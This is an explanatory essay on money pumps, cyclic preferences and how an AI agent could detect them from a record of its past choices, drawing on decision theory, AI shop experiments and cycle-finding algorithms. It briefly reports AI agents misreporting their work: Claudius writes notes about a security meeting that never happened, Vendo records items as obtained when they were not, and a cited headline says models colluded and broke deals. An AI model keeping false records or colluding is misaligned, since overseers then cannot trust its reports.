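# How an agent can tell from its past choices that its preferences are inconsistent

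## What a money pump is and what it takes to notice one

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts, that returns the agent to its starting holdings with less money. Philosophers and economists use the idea to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The usual pattern is a cycle. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and the same trades can then be repeated. Most writers on the subject take the preferences as known and ask what is wrong with them. But an agent reviewing its past trades knows, at best, what it chose and what it paid, and has to work out from those whether its preferences are cyclic.

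### One round of the pump

In May 1968 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein put a college student through a money pump in conversation. She and her colleague Paul Slovic were studying how people judge gambles, and the student had just taken part in an experiment. Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* includes an audio excerpt from the half-hour session. The talk turned on two bets:

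| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11/36, to win 1,600 points | 35/36, to win 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25/36, to lose 150 points | 1/36, to lose 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| The student's three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets pay almost the same on average. The student had said three times that he would rather play Bet B, yet he priced Bet A higher every time. Lichtenstein took his latest prices, 550 for Bet A and 400 for Bet B, and proposed a game.

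She said that if Bet A was worth 550 points to him, he ought to be willing to give her 550 points for it. He agreed, which left him 550 points down. She offered to swap Bet A for Bet B, which he preferred, and he accepted. Then she offered to buy Bet B for 401 points, one more than his own price, and he said he would certainly sell. He again had neither bet, and she was 149 points ahead. She could repeat these trades for as long as he stuck to his answers.

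As soon as he agrees to the swap, before the sale, the student in the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic remarks that he is losing money. He was right, because he had paid 550 points and now held a bet that he himself priced at 400. No single trade was bad by his own valuations, so the loss appears only when someone adds the trades up. The purchase was an even exchange, the swap was an improvement, and the sale brought him a point more than he thought the bet was worth.

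After seeing the loss, he still did not know which judgment to change. Before the game he had called his answers "kind of strange" but had no qualms about them. Afterwards he conceded that the pattern "ain't so good" and that he might alter something. He first considered lowering his price of 550 for Bet A. Lichtenstein pointed out that he would have to lower it to 399 or less, and he objected that he would be doing so only to look rational, because he would not part with the bet for that. The other option was to choose Bet A over Bet B, but he admitted that he would not be happier playing Bet A. By the end of the interview, he had not changed any of his judgments.

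One student's answers are little evidence about people in general, but his pattern was common, and later experimenters pumped many others. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs, one safe and one with a large prize, and later to price each bet separately. Of these students, 127 priced the large-prize bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one. A further experiment used real payoffs and included the two bets from the interview. The experimenter reminded each of 14 students of his earlier answers and asked for a final, considered one. In 32 percent of cases the student still chose the safe bet and priced the other higher, while the opposite reversal occurred in 5 percent.

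Their explanation is that people use different information when they price a bet than when they choose between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds of winning and the size of the possible loss. This helps explain why the student found nothing wrong when he went back over his answers one at a time.

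### Preferences that run in a circle

Here, an agent prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if it is disposed to choose A when both are on offer. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A ≻ B and B ≻ C, A ≻ C. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Preferences that form a cycle can't be transitive, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C would require A ≻ C, but the cycle includes C ≻ A.

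The student's answers make a cycle once sums of points count as options alongside the bets:

550 points ≻ 401 points ≻ Bet B ≻ Bet A ~ 550 points

The sign ~ marks indifference, because he valued Bet A at 550 points. At a price of 549 points, he would have strictly preferred the bet to the money, and Lichtenstein would still have finished 148 points ahead.

The argument against such preferences goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring its example. A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because in each case the prestige matters more to him than the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full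 professor, because the $1,000 difference outweighs rank. He pays the department head $25 to move from the assistant professorship to the associate one, and another $25 to move up to full professor. The department head then realizes that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor and offers to arrange that too, which would return him to the job he gave up in the first trade.

Davidson and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't involve bribes. If a choice is rational only when the person prefers no other option to the one chosen, Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another.

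Cyclic preferences can be turned into a money pump with one small assumption. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so will give up at least a little to get it. Suppose an agent with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A starts with A. It pays a small sum ε to move to C, another ε to move to B, and a third ε to get A back, so it ends up with A minus 3ε.

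Cyclic preferences make an agent vulnerable to exploitation, but exploitation occurs only when the trades take place and the agent bears the loss. Someone can have such preferences for years and lose nothing because nobody offers the swaps in the right order. In the interview, Lichtenstein demonstrated only a vulnerability, since the 149 points changed hands only in talk. Exploitation also doesn't require a cunning trader. In a talk on self-improving AI, Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, imagined a man who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The man wastes time and fuel driving around the bay, although nobody collects what he loses.

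### Foresight and hindsight

An obvious reply is that a person who sees the trades coming can refuse them. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" may well reject an offer and stop the pump. Rabinowicz makes the idea precise by reasoning backward from the last trade. The agent above knows that if it holds B, it will pay to return to A. Moving from C to B would therefore leave it with A minus 3ε, which it likes less than C. So it pays once to move from A to C, refuses the next offer, and ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

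Foresight does not fully protect an agent from being money-pumped. Rabinowicz found that if the trader repeats each refused offer, up to three offers in all, the same backward reasoning leads the agent to accept every one. Gustafsson doubts this version because it requires the agent to keep trusting its own rationality after it has chosen irrationally. He constructs another in which the agent pays at the first step and backward reasoning does not require that trust. Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but doubts that this alone makes them irrational.

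To foresee a money pump, an agent needs to know the full schedule of offers in advance and predict its own later choices. It can notice a pump afterwards without doing either, but it needs a choice record, which is a dated list of what it was offered, what it chose, what it gave up and under what conditions. An agent with no foresight can therefore be pumped and find out later, provided it kept the record. By contrast, an agent that reasons its way into Rabinowicz's persistent pump expects the loss from the outset.

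Foresight can also make the record harder to interpret. The agent that stopped the pump refused to trade C for B, although it prefers B to C. Anyone who inferred its preference from that refusal, including the agent itself later, would conclude that it prefers C to B and miss the cycle.

### The step Omohundro's argument takes for granted

Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the best-known reason to expect artificial agents to look for money pumps in their past. Almost any goal takes resources, by which he means space, time, matter and usable energy. According to Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a system is exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values, and a circular preference is the simplest way for that to happen. A system that can modify itself therefore has a reason to remove the circular preference, along with any other vulnerabilities, including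 those that let a bookmaker win money from it whatever happens. A theorem from the foundations of economics shows that a system with no such vulnerabilities behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probability. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems of every design will converge on that behavior.

The definition of exploitation is useful here because it judges the loss by the agent's own standards. The loss is easy to miss because every trade in a pump is an improvement by those standards. An agent that checks its trades one at a time will therefore find nothing wrong, and will notice the loss only if it compares what it has at the end with what it had at the beginning.

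Omohundro argues that if a self-improving system finds a situation that exposes one of its vulnerabilities, it "has an incentive to get rid of it." He defends the claim about the incentive but largely assumes that the system will find the vulnerability, on the ground that a self-improving system will consider all possible situations, whereas evolution corrects only the failures that actually occur. His own example of an animal shows why this assumption is questionable. A bird took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back and did the same every day for a month. Omohundro's point is that its ancestors had never met such bumpers, but the bird itself had a month of collisions to learn from and still didn't recognize its mistake.

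An artificial agent might do better by inspecting its own design, as Omohundro envisions. But he grants that builders may leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. Such a system may have no list of preferences to check, which makes its past choices the more accessible evidence. Omohundro also says that a system has an incentive to repair its preferences if the repair is not too expensive. A pump that takes a few cents a year may be cheaper to tolerate than to fix. An agent may also find the flaw and still be unwilling to give up any of the judgments that produce it, like the student in the interview, who recognized his loss at once.

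### What a correct diagnosis has to establish

An agent must show that its choices form a cycle before it can conclude from its record that it has been pumped. A loss is not enough, since people also lose money through bad luck and bad prices. A series of paid upgrades is not enough either. When Mr. S. pays his second $25, he has revealed that he prefers associate to assistant professor and full to associate, and those preferences are consistent. His choices form a cycle only if he then pays to become an assistant professor again.

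The choices must also express one set of preferences over the same options. Davidson and colleagues noted that Mr. S., in their example, makes his choices at different times, so each might reflect a momentary ranking that was rational while it lasted. They therefore treated preferences as dispositions that last over a period, and choices as evidence for them. If Mr. S. turned out to have changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices, they would reconsider whether his preferences were inconsistent. A slip, or a change in how someone phrases the question, can also produce circular choices that don't reflect settled preferences.

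Even the interview is open to some doubt. The student described his 550 points as a price for giving up Bet A, but Lichtenstein had him pay that amount to acquire it. People treat selling and buying prices differently. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, which asked for selling prices, bids for the bets with large prizes averaged $3.56 above expected value. In their second, which asked for buying prices and used a different set of bets, such bids were slightly below expected value. The student did agree that paying 550 was reasonable, and the pump would not have started if he had refused.

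Finally, the agent must be worse off by a measure it accepts. The man circling San Francisco Bay has wasted his afternoon only if he does not enjoy the drive. Similarly, a payment is a loss only if the agent would rather have kept what it paid with, so the agent must place a stable value on the currency. The student easily met this condition because he was playing for points and had lost 149 of them. When Lichtenstein began to explain how he had lost them, he told her that he had noticed immediately.

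## What the agent must record and keep between episodes

The student in Lichtenstein's interview noticed his loss at once because the money pump took only a few minutes and he could remember every step. An AI agent may make the same trades weeks apart. Each run of the agent is an episode, and the agent may lose its working memory when an episode ends. It then starts the next one knowing only what it can read in its record.

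Suppose that an AI agent looks after web hosting for a small company. Three plans cost the same each month, and the agent prefers one plan to another if it is better on at least two of three criteria:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Storage | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Support | Middle | Worst | Best |

The rule produces a cycle, although it sounds sensible. Plan A beats B on speed and support, B beats C on speed and storage, and C beats A on storage and support. *Money-Pump Arguments* credits an example of this kind to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. The agent has no reason to suspect a cycle, since it only compares its current plan with one alternative at a time. Each switch costs $20, which the agent considers worth paying for a better plan.

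### What goes into an entry

Each entry in the choice record needs eight fields. For each field, the table gives a mistake the agent could make by leaving it out.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Menu, including rejected options | The agent reads that it took plan C and concludes that it likes C best. C was the only plan on sale that day, so the choice revealed nothing. |
| Choice | The log lists an offer of C for A. The agent assumes that it accepted, but it had refused. |
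| Holdings before and after | The agent reads that it paid $20 for plan A in March. It cannot tell that it already had A in January. |
| Price | The agent finds that it is back on plan A and takes the trades for harmless. It misses the $60 that it paid in fees. |
| Date | The agent chose A over B three years ago and B over A last week. Without dates, a change of mind looks like a contradiction. |
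| Context | The agent chose whichever plan came first on the page. It later mistakes the effect of the order for a preference. |
| Information held at the time | The agent took C because the provider had overstated its storage. It later counts this as a preference for C as it really is. |
| Whether the agent could refuse | The provider closed plan A and moved its customers to C. The agent counts the move as its own choice. |

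A choice reveals a preference only over options the agent could have chosen instead. An agent that picks one plan from a menu of ten reveals up to nine preferences, but it can recover them later only if the record lists the other nine plans.

The record of each menu should show which options the agent examined and in what order, because an agent may not consider everything on offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents order meals or hire contractors for customers. Even when the buying agents received a hundred search results, most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. A record that listed all hundred as options would imply that the agent preferred its choice to the other 99, most of which it had never contacted. The order matters because the models were also strongly biased toward the first proposal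 to arrive, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

A record of outcomes may also not show whether the agent was free to choose. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran small shops in the company's offices, with another AI agent as its manager. The manager turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Someone who saw only the final prices would mistake the manager's refusals for Claudius's own decisions.

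### One cycle in three episodes

The hosting agent starts the year on plan A with $500 to spend. It makes one switch in each of three episodes:

| Episode | At the start | Menu | Choice | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Plan A, $500 | Keep A, or pay $20 for C | C | Plan C, $480 |
| February | Plan C, $480 | Keep C, or pay $20 for B | B | Plan B, $460 |
| March | Plan B, $460 | Keep B, or pay $20 for A | A | Plan A, $440 |

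Each row alone describes a harmless trade, in which the agent pays $20 for a plan that is better on two of three criteria. The first two rows together are also harmless, like the two promotions that Mr. S. bought. The agent must read all three rows together to see that it has bought back the plan it started with.

To join the rows, the agent must use the same name for the same option in every row. If the provider renames plan A in February and the agent copies the new name, the record will show four different plans and no cycle. Distinguishing options too finely also hides cycles. Gustafsson points out that any sequence of choices can look consistent if we describe the outcomes finely enough. "Plan A" and "plan A when I could have kept it for free" would then count as different options, and no record could contain a cycle. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality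 requires the agent to be indifferent between them. An agent can follow this proposal by recording such details separately, as context, rather than in the option's name.

### A balance and a table of pairs

An agent with little storage might keep only a running balance of its holdings and money. Two entries are enough to reveal the loss: plan A and $500 in January, and plan A and $440 at the end of March. But the agent can't tell from the balance which preferences caused the loss, or whether preferences caused it at all, since a $60 repair bill would have left the same figures. The balance is also hard to interpret when the holdings differ. At the end of February the agent had plan B and $460, and it couldn't tell whether it was worse off than in January without putting a value on the change of plan.

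To find the cause, the agent needs a table of pairwise choices, which records what it chose each time it had to decide between two options. Here the three entries are C over A, B over C and A over B, which form the cycle. But the table doesn't record money. The agent would have made the same entries if it had only advised three companies, each choosing between two plans, and it would have lost nothing. To establish that its own preferences lost it money, the agent needs both the table, which can show that it is vulnerable, and the balance, which can show the loss.

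The table also grows quickly. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three plans make 3 pairs and 100 plans make 4,950. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents stocked 20 simulated vending machines from a catalog of 1,372 products, which make 940,506 pairs. A computer can easily store that many entries, but an agent that faced one pair a day would need more than 13 years to fill in even 4,950. Most of the table will therefore stay empty, and a cycle will show up only if the agent has faced every pair in it.

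### Several traders and several copies

The pump in the example could have involved three resellers who each sold the agent one plan and earned $20 from an honest sale, without knowing about the others. If the agent keeps a separate file for each supplier, every file will contain one upgrade and no loss.

Parallel copies of an agent make the loss harder to find, because the trades no longer have to happen in sequence. Suppose a company has three websites, on plans A, C and B, and a copy of the agent manages each. One afternoon a broker offers each copy the plan it prefers to its current one, for $20, and all three accept. The websites are now on plans C, B and A. If it doesn't matter which website has which plan, the company has what it had in the morning, less $60.

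Each copy made only one trade, and that trade was an improvement, so it could keep a perfect log for years and find nothing wrong. The copies therefore have to pool their entries, using a common clock and the same names for the plans. The entries must also show whose plans and money they concern. If the three websites had belonged to different companies, each company would have paid $20 for a plan that the agent ranks above the company's old one, so no company would have paid for nothing.

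Dividing work among agents can hide a loss in the same way. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés where Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has a lead agent direct sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. If one agent in such a business saw only purchase prices and another saw only sale prices, neither would notice if the business bought something for 550 and sold it for 401, as Lichtenstein's student did.

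### Logs, summaries and who can write to them

A full log preserves the most evidence, but it may not fit in a language model's context window, the text the model can process at one time. In the first phase of Project Vend, in early 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius note-taking tools because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the model's context window. An agent in that position has to summarize, and a summary can leave out the evidence of a cycle. For example, the note "switched to a better plan for $20" omits both the old plan and the new one.

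A ranking is a misleading record of the agent's past choices because it looks complete but can't represent a cycle. If the agent reduces its choices to a score for each plan, or to a list of plans from best to worst, the result is transitive even if the agent chose A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent that consulted such a summary would conclude that its preferences were consistent and that nobody could use it as a money pump.

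The agent can avoid this by keeping the full log outside the model and searching it when necessary. AutoVend works roughly like that. Its agents can query the database of operating records but cannot alter it, and they have a separate notebook that they can overwrite.

Keeping the two apart is wise because agents sometimes record things that did not happen. Claudius once claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, and its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff about the episode. Anthropic confirms that no such meeting took place. In 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried out an agent called Vendo. According to Lichtenberg, it received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders, and recorded items as obtained when it had not obtained them. An agent that searched notes like these for a money pump might find trades it never made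 and miss some that it did make.

Other people can also put false entries into the record. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic reports, an employee convinced Claudius without any evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for its manager. A trader could similarly tell an agent that it had always preferred B to A. It is safer for the trading system to record the menu, the payment and the holdings, and for the agent to add what it knew and why it chose as it did, marking anything a customer told it as a claim. Nobody, including the agent, should be able to rewrite an old entry.

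### Whether the past should affect the next trade

An agent with a good record of its past choices can use that record to detect a money pump. It might also use the record to refuse trades because it has already paid too much or once had the same thing for free. Whether such refusals are rational is disputed.

*Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a principle called decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's successive choices, with a branch for each option. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. In March, the hosting agent can have plan B and $460 or plan A and $440. It thinks plan A is worth over $20 more than plan B, so it should pay. It had plan A for free in January, but that is no longer an option, so it doesn't affect whether paying is rational.

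The principle doesn't require the agent to forget anything. Critics object that it describes an agent without memory, and that a real agent would remember that it used to have plan A and would not buy it back. But Gustafsson's agents know the whole tree in advance, including the branches they did not take. They treat the lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost and give it no weight, because no later choice can undo the loss. Memory can still influence a choice without violating the principle. If the hosting agent has learned from three months of fees to expect another offer in April, it may refuse because of what it now knows about a part of the tree that it can still reach.

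Some philosophers go further and recommend resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and following it even when one would otherwise choose differently. An agent that resolved at the start of the year to keep plan A would turn down C in January, although it prefers C, and would still have A and $500 in April, which is better by its own standards than A and $440. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is a good reason to adopt the resolution but not to keep it. When the offer arrives, the agent is choosing between A and C, so refusing means acting against its preference for C. Someone who thinks rationality applies to whole plans, and not to each step separately, need not accept this.

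Gustafsson also considers an agent that revises its preferences to fit the plan. He sees nothing irrational in this, and it would stop the money pump. But having to give up the old preferences to escape exploitation counts against them. That is a problem for someone defending cyclic preferences, but not for an agent reading its record to find out whether its preferences are at fault.

An agent that accepts separability can still diagnose inconsistency in its preferences, because the principle limits what can justify a choice, not what the agent can learn from its past. But using memory to justify choices and using it to learn from them can interfere with each other. A refusal meant to stop a pump can hide the cycle in the agent's preferences, as it did for the agent with foresight, so the agent should record its reason along with the refusal.

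### Catching on after a round or two

If a single trader keeps repeating the same three offers to an agent that remembers them, the agent would plausibly catch on after a round or two and stop trading. The hosting agent would then lose $60 or $120, a tolerable loss. People often dismiss money pumps for this reason.

But the trades that make up a cycle could be spread among many traders. If each trader makes only one offer, and the offers are spread over several years, the agent never completes a cycle with any of them. It might respond to its losses by refusing to deal with the last trader, who has taken only $20, but this would leave its preferences unchanged when the next trader arrives. The traders don't need to conspire, since each has a reason to sell the agent something it prefers to what it has. The agent has to remove the cycle from its preferences, and it can find the cycle only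 by combining its records of all the traders.

The traders also have to work to find out what the agent prefers. If the agent repairs each cycle soon after someone begins to exploit it, the income from one or two rounds may not cover the cost of finding the next cycle.

One round can also be expensive. In a version of the pump that Gustafsson designed to take payment at the first step, the agent pays more than $1,000,000 for something it could have kept. He assumes only that the agent's preferences would stay the same if the less preferred option were slightly improved, for example by a penny. Noticing the problem afterwards would help that agent little, and a record of earlier trades would not have warned it, because there were none.

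### What AI shopkeepers do with their records

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a language-model agent with persistent memory recognizes a money pump. Such a test would offer the agent trades that complete a cycle in its own earlier choices, then check whether it finds the cycle in its record. Magentic Marketplace is close to the right setting, but each buying agent fills a single customer's request, so it has no earlier losses to remember. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which agents run shops long enough to repeat a costly mistake.

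*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent could see only the most recent part of its history, usually 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but it could store anything in a scratchpad and two databases. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. It wrote a long summary of every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of these summaries. GPT-4o mini, tested with limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, did worse when it could see more of its history.

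Claudius had a similar problem in the first phase of Project Vend, in a real shop. An employee asked whether it made sense to offer Anthropic's staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of the customers. Claudius agreed that it didn't, announced that it would end discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes." So an agent can acknowledge a recurring loss without changing the behavior that causes it.

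In the second phase, weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, it had software for tracking customers and orders, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic likens such procedures to an institutional memory. But people had noticed the losses and written the procedures, so the improvement is little evidence that Claudius could have found the problem itself. Anthropic had also switched to newer models, and its staff had grown tired of asking for discounts, which may also have helped.

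A record that tracks only one kind of loss can miss the same loss in another form. After the manager arrived, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. Someone who recorded only discounts would have mistaken this for a success.

Newer agents earn more. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could do much better at running the vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the simulation, which lasts a year and includes adversarial suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competition between models with the highest average balance, $11,182. These results measure how much money an agent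 ends up with. A profitable agent can still have many avoidable losses, and the results do not show whether it noticed them.

AutoVend offers the closest look at how recent agents use feedback. Shi and colleagues ran five models three times each for 180 simulated days. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,350 yuan, compared with 210,970 for a simple rule-based program, and the other four models finished below the program. But GPT-6.1 Sol also had the largest shortfall from poor pricing, about 30 yuan per machine per day, or some 600 yuan a day across its 20 machines, which it would not have noticed from its growing balance.

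The agents did not clearly improve with experience. Daily growth in assets was lower late in the simulation than early on in 13 of the 15 runs, but conditions changed over the period, so the comparison cannot show whether the agents learned from feedback. Shi and colleagues also describe individual mistakes as illustrations, not as evidence of how common such mistakes are. In one run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including products that had sold nothing in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse, although it could have looked up both the sales and the stock.

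GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an error but later repeated it. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine instead. On day 168, it made the same four requests, which were again rejected, and then made the same correction.

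## Searching the record for cycles and measuring them

GLM-5.3-Flash could have found its repeated error by searching its log for the same four requests. A cycle of preferences is harder to spot because every entry in the cycle can be different. The agent has to combine entries, and how it should do this depends on whether they are choices between options, swaps of one quantity for another, or purchases at given prices.

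### Arrows between options

An agent can draw its choices as a graph in which each option is a point and each choice adds an arrow from the option the agent took to every option it rejected. The hosting agent's three switches give C → A, B → C and A → B. These arrows form a cycle, because following them from A leads to B, then to C, and back to A.

For a longer record, a computer can use depth-first search. It starts at any option and follows arrows, keeping track of which options are on its current path. If an arrow leads to an option already on that path, the search has found a cycle. If it runs out of new arrows, it backs up a step and tries another arrow from there. It follows each arrow only once, so doubling the record roughly doubles the work.

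Suppose the hosting agent has also chosen a plan D over A, and B over a plan E. A search that starts at D goes to A and then to B. If it tries E next, it finds no arrows leading out and returns to B. It then goes from B to C and from C to A, which is already on the path, so A, B and C form a cycle. D and E are outside the cycle, with D ranked above its three plans and E below them, so the agent can still rely on that part of its ranking.

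A record with one cycle often has many, and listing them all can take too long. The agent can instead divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are groups of options where you can get from any member to every other by following the arrows. Here the groups are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. Every cycle lies inside one group, and any group with more than one member contains a cycle.

A closed path isn't always an inconsistency. An agent that is indifferent between A, B and C must still pick something when it faces two of them, and its picks may happen to form a closed path. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe a condition for choices from menus that allows for this. Marcel Richter's 1966 congruence axiom forbids a closed path only if at least one of its arrows stands for a strict preference. Applying the axiom requires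 knowing every option the agent would have accepted from each menu, and a log normally shows only the one it took. But a payment can show that a preference is strict. The hosting agent would not have paid $20 to switch between plans it considered equally good.

If the agent has faced every pair of options, it needs to look only for cycles of three options. Suppose it chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. It must also have chosen between A and C. If it took C, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it took A, then A, C and D form one. This shortcut fails when the record has gaps, because the record may then contain a cycle of four but none of three.

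### Exchange rates around a loop

Some agents trade quantities of things. Suppose the hosting agent holds prepaid credits for computing, storage and bandwidth. It swaps 100 computing credits for 95 storage credits, and later swaps storage for bandwidth and bandwidth for computing at the same rate of 0.95. It ends up with 85.74 computing credits, which is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 of what it started with, although the log records no fee.

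The product of the rates around the whole loop determines whether the agent gains or loses. A single rate below 1 doesn't show a loss, since a storage credit may be worth more than a computing credit. If the last swap had been at 1.12, the product would have been 1.011 and the agent would have gained.

With many kinds of credit, there are too many loops to multiply out one by one. Logarithms help because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051, and three of these add up to −0.154, the logarithm of 0.857. For each trade, the agent can draw an arrow from what it gave up to what it received, with a length equal to the logarithm of the rate. A loop that loses credits is then a closed path with negative total length.

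The Bellman-Ford algorithm is a standard way to find a negative loop. It gives every kind of credit a score of zero and then goes through all the arrows repeatedly. Whenever the score at the start of an arrow plus the arrow's length is lower than the score at its end, the algorithm lowers the end score to that sum. With *n* kinds of credit and no negative loop, the scores stop changing after at most *n* − 1 passes. If a score still falls on the next pass, there is a negative loop. If the agent has accepted several rates for the same swap, it should use the lowest, because that rate reveals the most about what it will accept.

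The method assumes that the agent would accept the same rates for small and large amounts. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues describe a similar logarithmic test for purchases in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, which checks for preferences that stay the same when all quantities grow in proportion. An agent short of computing credits may refuse a rate that it accepted when it had plenty. Multiplying rates from different occasions can then produce a loop that the agent would never complete. If the agent did complete the loop, as in the example, it lost the credits whatever its preferences were.

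### Purchases at changing prices

An agent with a budget chooses among the bundles of goods it can afford. Its record usually lists only what it bought and at what prices, but these are enough to work out which other bundles it could have bought. Suppose the hosting agent buys computing and storage by the unit. In the first month the prices are (2, 1), meaning $2 per unit of computing and $1 per unit of storage, and it buys (4, 2), meaning four units of computing and two of storage. In the second month the prices are (1, 2) and it buys (2, 4).

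| | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First month, prices (2, 1) | $10, bought | $8 |
| Second month, prices (1, 2) | $8 | $10, bought |

In each month, the agent paid $10 for one bundle when it could have had the other for $8. It bought more of each good when that good was expensive.

When an agent buys a bundle *x* at prices *p*, the purchase directly reveals a preference for *x* over every bundle *y* that would have cost no more, meaning *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*. Here *p*·*x* is the cost of *x*, the sum of each price times the quantity. The preference is strict if *y* would have cost strictly less, because the buyer could have taken *y* and saved some money, which is also worth something (Smeulders, 2015, *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*). If one purchase reveals a preference for *x* over *y* and another for *y* over *z*, together they indirectly reveal a preference for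 *x* over *z*.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if the record reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, directly or indirectly, no purchase directly reveals a strict preference for *y* over *x*. The two months above violate GARP because each month's purchase reveals a strict preference for that month's bundle over the other.

In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that a record satisfies GARP exactly when some stable utility function explains it. A utility function gives each bundle a number, and it explains the record if no affordable bundle ever had a higher number than the one the agent bought. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, the theorem needs the assumption that more is better, because otherwise a function that gave every bundle the same number would explain any record.

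Afriat's theorem also provides a test by arithmetic. For each purchase *t*, the agent looks for a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*)

In words, bundle *s* can be better than bundle *t* by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost. For the two months, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

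If the agent had bought the same bundles in the opposite months, it would have spent $8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $10. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 would then satisfy the inequalities. One utility function that explains those purchases assigns *a* units of computing and *b* units of storage a utility equal to the smaller of 2*a* + *b* − 8 and *a* + 2*b* − 8. Other functions would fit too, so the agent cannot learn exactly what its preferences are from a consistent record.

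For a longer record, the agent can check GARP with a table that has a row and a column for each purchase:

1. Mark row *i*, column *j* if bundle *j* would have cost no more than bundle *i* when the agent bought *i*.
2. Take each purchase *k* in turn. Wherever row *i* has a mark in column *k* and row *k* has a mark in column *j*, mark row *i*, column *j* as well.
3. Look for a mark in row *i*, column *j* where bundle *i* would have cost strictly less than bundle *j* when the agent bought *j*. Any such mark is a violation of GARP.

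The second step, Warshall's algorithm, computes the table's transitive closure, which has a mark wherever a chain of purchases connects two bundles. For 26 purchases it takes 26³ = 17,576 operations, which a computer finishes almost at once. With only two goods, the agent can skip this step, because if there is any violation, there is also one between just two purchases.

A GARP violation can be harmless when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a buyer who takes one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). The buyer violates GARP by choosing the more expensive good both times. But if the buyer likes the two goods equally and has $3 to spend, no other choice is better, because the dollar left over from buying the cheaper good would buy nothing. This explanation doesn't apply to a buyer who can spend the leftover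 dollar on something divisible, or to an agent that keeps its unspent money and values it.

### Three measures of severity

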